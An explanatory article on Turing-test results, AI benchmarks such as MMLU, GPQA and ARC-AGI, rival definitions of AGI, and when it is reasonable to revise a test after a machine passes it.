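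The researchers had registered a prediction that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. It had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns in an earlier version of the game. But when judges could ask as many questions as they liked, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

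The language clues that judges used most were misleading. In 23 of the exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were right in only 2 and wrong in 15. They did better when they asked questions designed to expose known weaknesses of language models.

This is good evidence that the American result wasn't limited to English, but the study was small. That made passing easier, because the model passed if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. If judges could really identify the human 60% of the time, a study with 36 games and no undecided judges would fail to detect this about five times in six. With undecided judges left out, the Finnish results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 67%. The model also had a little help, because the software gave it the length of the human's answer to match.

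A machine that passes for a person in a short typed conversation won't necessarily do so in other versions of the test. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 72,191 short tests with 37 AI systems, covering six tasks, from conversation and word association to estimating colours. It describes the gap between people and AI as narrowing but not closed.

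### Who changed their mind about the Turing test?

The philosophers best known for rejecting the Turing test did so long before any machine came close to passing it, so their arguments, whether or not they are right, were not a response to GPT-4.5. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. Block thought this machine would pass the test but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

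Bergen looks more like someone who changed position. After the three-party study, he said that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. But he and Jones had already mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in 2023, in the paper that reported GPT-4's failure, so the later success strengthened a doubt they had already expressed.

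Some demands for a longer or harder test are old too. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must fool at least two of the judges, and on average the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. None of Jones and Bergen's experiments came close to those conditions. Anyone who insisted on such rules in 2002 can consistently say that no machine has passed yet.

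People whose earlier views aren't on record are harder to judge. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, about the 2025 result, said that nobody should call it a pass until AI succeeded under stricter conditions. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) called for a new benchmark. Each might be a moved goalpost or a long-held opinion.

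Wellyanto and colleagues proposed a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game, in November 2026 because language models now do well at Turing's version. In their game, a machine has to imitate a particular person to somebody who knows that person. Their system used ten years of one researcher's private messages. Judges chose the system over the researcher's friends, who were also imitating the researcher, in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Both results could be chance. The team hasn't moved the goalposts, because it still credits existing models with performing strongly on the old test.

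### Do people redraw the line?

Statements by a few prominent people can't show whether the public reacts the same way. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments that tested this, run by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then both at Stanford University. They began with 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large gap on the rest.

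Roughly 800 other people then read an article, either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable traits of trees, with half assigned to each. Afterward, they all rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people who had just read about AI's progress to downgrade the abilities that humans share with AI. Instead, these readers considered logic and language just as essential to being human as people who had read about trees did. That contradicts the AI effect as it is usually described. People seem to put more weight on what machines lack without putting less on what machines can do.

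The result held up in further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all. One showed that merely mentioning AI's advances was enough to produce the effect. Others tested whether it arose because participants thought of a non-human thing as human or guessed what the researchers wanted. The effect may still be small, even if it is statistically reliable. With about 400 people in each group, a study can usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation (2.8 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.2).

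The experiments did not quite measure moving goalposts, because participants rated what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. Each person also gave only one set of ratings, so nobody set a standard and then changed it. Some of the attributes that rose in importance, including humour, morality and love, also appear in the list of objections Turing collected in 1950. Reading about AI may have reminded people of long-standing ideas about what separates humans from machines, rather than leading them to form new ones.

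Santoro and Monin write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They wonder whether regular users still feel threatened by AI. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every day might be used to its abilities, or might have more reasons to look for something it can't do.

### The opposite mistake

People also give machines too much credit. Psychologists and computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect, after the chatbot that Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA had no knowledge of the world. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by searching each message for keywords and turning the user's own words into a question. If a user wrote "My boyfriend made me come here," it replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?"

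Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in ELIZA and attributed understanding to it, sometimes even when they knew how it worked. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His daughter Miriam has since argued that he misread some of these people, who may just have needed an outlet for their feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many users helped ELIZA by avoiding questions it couldn't handle, while others tried hard to make it fail.

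That difference probably explains why ELIZA impressed its early users but does badly in Turing tests. Judges who are actively looking for a machine take ELIZA for a person only about 17% to 23% of the time, though even that isn't negligible for a program that only rearranges its users' words. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, ELIZA scored 22% and GPT-3.5 scored 20%, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer code. A crude program can therefore score as well as a much more capable one, which is a reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence.

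Hofstadter, who made Tesler's remark famous, also wrote at length about the ELIZA effect. His simplest example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". Hardly anyone believes that the machine is grateful, but it is much more tempting to believe this of a chatbot that thanks its user at length and in a fitting tone. The same person can show both effects, for example by confiding in a chatbot and later telling a colleague that it only predicts the next word.

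## How have benchmarks and definitions of general intelligence changed since 2020?

Machines took about 75 years to do well at Turing's game, but more recent tests of AI have lasted far less time. Models passed the estimated score of human experts on one broad knowledge test in just over three years, and the measured score of experts on a harder one in ten months. The designers of a well-known series of puzzles are already planning a fourth version. Definitions of AGI have also multiplied, and in September 2026 two technology executives said AGI had arrived but did not say what they meant by it.

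### Three tests of knowledge

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020 to measure how much a language model had learned from its training text. Earlier benchmarks were of little use by then because models had beaten them within about a year. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

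Each question in the MMLU benchmark has four options, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%, already above the 34.5% scored by people recruited online. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would get about 90%, based partly on the marks of top candidates in real exams, since no group of experts sat the whole test.

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and Google reported 90% for Gemini Ultra that December. By late 2024 the leading models all scored around 90%, too close together for the benchmark to separate them, which is called saturation. Saturation can happen well below 100%. Researchers who rechecked a sample of MMLU in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, so even a knowledgeable system may not be able to score much above the low nineties.

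David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023 to study how people could supervise an AI that knew more than they did, although GPQA is often treated as MMLU's successor. They needed questions whose answers an intelligent outsider couldn't check, so they collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%.

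AI companies soon began to advertise their results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had not. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 scored about 78%, while the experts with PhDs it had recruited scored 70%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, citing the saturation of MMLU as a reason. Specialists from around the world wrote the questions. The organisers tested each question on leading models and rejected any the models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. GPT-4o got about 3% and o1 about 8%. The organisers published no human score. They said at the outset that a high score would not by itself show that a system was AGI.

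AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 57.2% on the exam when it could use tools. The exam could therefore still distinguish between models 20 months after its release.

| | MMLU | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2020 | November 2023 | January 2025 |
| Early score | 44% (GPT-3) | 39% (GPT-4) | 8% (o1) |
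| Non-experts | 34.5% | 34%, with web search | Not measured |
| Experts | About 90% (estimate) | 65%; 70% on Diamond | Not measured |
| Later score | 90% (Gemini Ultra, December 2023) | 92% on Diamond (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 57% with tools (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Time until a model passed the experts | 39 months | 10 months, on Diamond | No expert score to pass |

Each of these tests is harder for people than the one before. A good student could do fairly well on much of MMLU, but hardly anyone could answer more than a few questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

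### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI series took the opposite approach. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019 to test whether a machine could work out something new instead of recalling what it had seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, each first grid might contain several empty boxes, and each second grid the same boxes with the largest filled in red. The test-taker then gets a new grid of boxes and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid, cell by cell.

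Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, simple counting and basic geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a similar hidden set, or 88% with far more computing power.

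Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the competitions, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids, but the rules involved more steps, and some required the test-taker to work out what a shape stood for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

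The foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two ordinary people solved each task, out of as many as ten who tried it. The average tester scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why the average was so low and mentions a case in which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

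AI systems passed that average within nine months. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks by adding its own software to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Competition entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, took longer, with the best scoring 24% in 2025. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden tasks and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

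### Why there was a third version

By late 2025 the foundation suspected that models had been trained on material like its ARC tasks. These tasks are stored as grids of numbers that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent only the numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's written working still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but they couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

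A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the foundation thought this was no longer enough. A company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The hidden tasks would then contain little that was new to the model.

The foundation also wanted to test abilities that a still picture can't show. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block slide sideways, and gradually work out that the block must reach a certain corner without touching anything blue. The games include no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones.

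The score depends on how many moves the player makes. If h is the number of moves in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the AI makes, then an AI that is slower than the baseline scores:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

An AI that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 25% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or about 4.8%.

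The leading models did much worse than that at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Most failed on levels designed as tutorials.

The foundation made its scoring slightly more lenient a few weeks later. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline had been the second-best human player on each level, so one lucky early choice could set a baseline that nobody else could reach by reasoning. The foundation switched to the median player and also let players make up for a poor level by beating the baseline on others. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

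The median covers only players who finished the level, so it is well above what a typical person achieves over a whole game. The foundation's figures for the public games show that players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of the 14 people who tried one game completed it, while all ten who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

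### When do the new versions stop?

In December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this rule, a machine that beats one set of puzzles isn't AGI if the designers can still create another set that people find easy and the machine can't do.

The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". The paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

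### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results on 55 games that the public can't see. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own system for managing long conversations.

The difference is what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, each move is a new request, and the model can read the notes it wrote in its earlier replies but not the private reasoning behind them. A person in the same position would forget everything after each move except what they had written down. The adapter keeps the private reasoning between requests and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

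OpenAI had raised this problem in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that Sol was working out each game from scratch at every move, and that the testing software deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

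The effect was even clearer with Astra. The table shows some of its results at different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard set-up. The 37-point gap between its best scores with and without the adapter therefore shows how much the result depends on what the model can retain between moves. OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and its coding agent, so the gap doesn't mean that the adapter supplied the solutions.

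The gap also makes it easy to exaggerate how much Astra improved on its predecessor, Sol. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that many reports, including one by Constantin's own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. On that set-up, Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra's scores led the foundation to change how it reports results. In its spring paper, it had said that official scores would not use a "harness", meaning extra software around the model. One reason was an experiment with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the harness seemed to rely on what its builders had learned about particular games. OpenAI's adapter is not specific to ARC, and since September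 the foundation has published both kinds of score, clearly labelled. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong. People were still much cheaper, since ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games once.

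OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation agreed but did not call Astra AGI. In April it had written that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". In September it said that the benchmark's games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite endings, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It added that it had warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

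### Results since September

Results for newer models also include separate scores with and without an adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it in results released on 4 December, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported the 100% result in November, along with users' complaints about the model's faults.

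Much smaller systems are catching up as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one, built on a freely available Chinese model, that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. No entry has yet won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will test whether a system can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. Chollet's rule would apply to these tasks only if ordinary people find them easy.

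### Definitions of AGI

The economic standard in OpenAI's charter dates from 2018. The charter doesn't specify who would measure whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, or whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more definite definition for their contract, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. This threshold depends on profit rather than the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system that earned enough would count as AGI, while one that could do every office job but earned little would not. In October 2025 the companies announced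 a revised agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 definition compares AI with one well-educated adult, based their scoring on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. They divided mental ability into ten areas and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
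- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. A model with that zero and full marks in the other nine areas would score 90.

By contrast, Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. They defined this as competence across many fields at roughly the level of an individual person. As evidence, they cited success in the Turing test, university-level exams and mathematical research. They argued that critics often ask for things no human has, such as mastery of every subject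 or freedom from error, and that an intelligent system need not think the way people do.

| Definition | What a system must do | Has any system done it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Disputed, with no agreed measurement |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement, as reported in 2024 | Be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit | Not when the report appeared |
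| Chollet's rule, 2024 | Leave no tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI | No, according to the ARC Prize Foundation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas | Not by 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |
| *Nature* comment, 2026 | Show broad competence at about the level of one person | Yes, according to its four authors |

### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release of Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". He told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, noted that neither statement included a definition or a test. Huang had been more specific in 2024, when he said that AI could reach AGI within five years if the term meant passing every test that people take.

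There is no generally accepted test for AGI, so the Society assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Some come from recent benchmarks, on which Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Many of the older proposals are not exams. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make coffee, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that it should be able to do ordinary paid jobs. The Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. Even for the Turing test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

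It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, while Astra had converted it into a form a computer could check. The proof is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole than about the product Brockman was describing.

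### Movement in both directions

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove the boundary between machine and human intelligence instead of redrawing it. This amounts to a reversal of the AI effect. Musser also writes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential abilities.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from skill, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but not very good, like the first large language models. He thinks many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is a much higher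 bar.

Other researchers ask for more than broad ability. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet and should learn from far less text than a person reads. Ben Goertzel, another early researcher, said that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's requirement goes beyond human performance, and many people would struggle to show the creativity Goertzel has in mind. Both men may have held these views long before Astra, however.

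In late 2024, before Astra existed, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published a list of ten tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-worthy discoveries. According to the AGI Society, they would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus cited the list again in his reply to Huang. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust the model's ability is. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

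Companies have moved in the other direction by emphasising tests that their models pass. OpenAI's announcement highlighted Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't show whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark it had created from the work of people in dozens of occupations.

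The research group Epoch AI has since tried newer models on some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's AI capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is for skilled staff at one organisation, so the result doesn't settle whether the models outperform people at most kinds of paid work.

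The companies don't agree among themselves either. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that human-level AGI may arrive within the next decade or may take longer. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, is a co-author.

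## When is it right to change a test after a machine has passed it?

People put less trust in chess, the Turing test and the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measures of machine intelligence after machines did well at them. Defenders of such changes argue that a machine's success can show that a test was bad. Their opponents reply that a critic can claim this after every success, so no machine could ever prove the critic wrong. Which side is right in each case depends mainly on whether there is evidence besides the machine's success that the test was weak.

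### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability tend to fail. Suppose 20 out of 100 machines can reason. If 90% of those 20 pass a reasoning test, and only 5% of the other 80 do, then 22 machines pass, and 18 of them can reason. A machine that passes has an 82% chance of being able to reason.

Now suppose researchers discover a shortcut that lets 80% of the machines that can't reason pass. Then 64 of those machines pass, along with 18 that can reason. The chance that a machine that passes can reason falls to 22% (18 out of 82), barely more than the 20% before the test.

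In general, let p be the probability of the ability before the test, a the pass rate with the ability, and b the pass rate without it:

probability of the ability after a pass = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

- b = 0.05: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04) ≈ 0.82
- b = 0.8: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64) ≈ 0.22

A critic who wants to discount a pass has to show that b, the chance that a machine without the ability would pass, is high. That takes evidence beyond the pass itself. The argument "This machine can't reason, but it passed, so machines that can't reason must often pass" is circular because it starts by assuming that the machine can't reason.

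An unexpected pass justifies some extra suspicion of the test, and how much depends on the critic's earlier doubts. Suppose she thought there was a 5% chance that b was 0.8 and a 95% chance that it was 0.05. The overall chance of a pass was then 0.18 + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.25. After the pass, her suspicion that the test is weak should rise from 5% to about 16%, but she should still think it 72% likely that the machine can reason (0.18 ÷ 0.25). She would need further evidence to lower that to 22%.

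Researchers can find such evidence by giving the test to a system that everybody agrees lacks the ability, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA. They can also study how the successful machine works, look for leaked answers, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the brightness of a video game.

### A machine with every answer written down

Ned Block's machine with "the intelligence of a toaster" is the best-known argument that a mindless system could pass the Turing test. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first gave the test its strongest form. Human judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he removed them and considered a definition instead. On this definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. He then imagined a machine that meets the definition:

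1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
4. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

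The machine can chat for an hour without working anything out. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Block claimed only that some ways of producing an answer, such as looking it up in a complete list, don't count as intelligence. He didn't think a machine has to work the way people do to be intelligent. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently.

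One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block discusses an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition and one imaginary exception is enough to refute it.

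That reply works against anyone who says that intelligence simply is the ability to converse, but it doesn't show that a real machine's pass is weak evidence. If a mindless machine needs more storage than the universe could hold, no real machine has passed that way, and b stays low. Block also suggested that a much smaller list, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads questions. We would have good reason to raise b if somebody built such a machine or showed that an existing chatbot works that way.

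Hanoch Ben-Yami, another philosopher, argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence through its use of language, not its inner workings. If so, making the test conversation more searching might be a better remedy than inspecting how the machine works.

Defenders of a test can also change it to protect their view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that an intelligent system must also avoid an explosion in the number of possibilities it has to search, which would rule out the giant list. Block called this addition "ad hoc", because the next counterexample might require another condition. He also pointed out that it is a condition on how the machine works inside, which he had been arguing for.

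### Buying skill

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a similar argument about real machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill, how well a system does a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills. Two students may get the same mark in a Finnish exam after one has studied for a year and the other for ten. They have the same skill, but the first seems to learn faster. If she already spoke Estonian, a closely related language, her result is less impressive. Chollet therefore accounts for prior knowledge and practice, and also for how different the new tasks are from familiar ones.

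A developer can give a machine skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by having it practice a huge amount. The program OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

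Chollet's distinction explains why chess seemed such a good test. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true of human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so somebody who plays well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other difficult things too. A program's builders can make it play well without giving it that ability to learn. In terms of the earlier example, b is low when people take the test and high when machines do. Because of this difference, it is not a double standard to treat the same result differently for people and machines.

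Chollet thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the intelligence of the researchers with that of the program they wrote. If an engineer solves one IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program can solve that puzzle but can't work out a new one, as the engineer did.

This is a strong argument against treating chess as proof of general intelligence, but it has limits. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. A patient who needs a diagnosis has no reason to care how many examples the system trained on. Chollet's theory also rules out in advance that any single skill, however hard, could prove intelligence. Someone who uses "intelligent" to mean "able to do difficult things" is using the word differently from Chollet, not making a mistake.

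In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that neural networks could handle only situations similar to those in their training, like a program that looks up the nearest stored example. He accepted that later systems might do better. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to explain as the result of looking up similar examples.

### The danger of an endless retreat

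Each of these arguments for discounting a success can be reasonable, but someone who always has another one can never be proved wrong. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) compare this habit to a bad scientific theory in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment in which they credit current models with general intelligence. A hypothesis is dogma, they argue, if it always predicts failure just beyond what machines can currently do and is revised whenever they succeed.

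*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes the same point about whether to believe what AI systems report about their inner states. The paper accepts that caution about such reports is reasonable and that the effects of training deserve attention. But it argues that together such doubts can form an "epistemic immune system", which protects a belief against any evidence. An ordinary sceptic, in the paper's account, welcomes the question of what evidence would count and changes her mind when that evidence arrives.

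A critic who keeps concluding that her tests were weak should also doubt her own judgement. Suppose she was 95% sure that each of five tests was sound, but called all five weak after machines passed them. If faults in the tests were unrelated, then by her own estimates the chance that all five were weak was 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. She was either wrong about the machines or far too confident about the tests.

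If a critic has rejected several tests after machines passed them, her best defence is that the tests' faults were related. Chollet makes this kind of argument, in which one error, inferring general intelligence from skill at a known task, would explain why chess, Go and video games all misled people. But a critic can properly use this defence only once, because after naming the error she should be able to design a test that avoids it and then accept the result.

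*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay that grew out of a graduate seminar, uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's work to separate good revisions from bad ones. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Earlier, followers of Ptolemy, who believed that everything circled the Earth, had kept adding smaller circles to the planets' paths, which fitted past observations but predicted nothing new. The essay applies the same standard to AI's critics, whose revisions are good if they produce a new test and a new prediction rather than only protecting the old conclusion.

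The essay counts the ARC-AGI series as a good way to change a test, because each version names the abilities it tests, such as exploration and planning in the third. That is partly fair, but designers who are looking for tasks that models can't do risk little by predicting that current models will fail. The ARC Prize Foundation took a bigger risk when it predicted that people would stay more efficient than machines at ARC-AGI-3, and that prediction failed.

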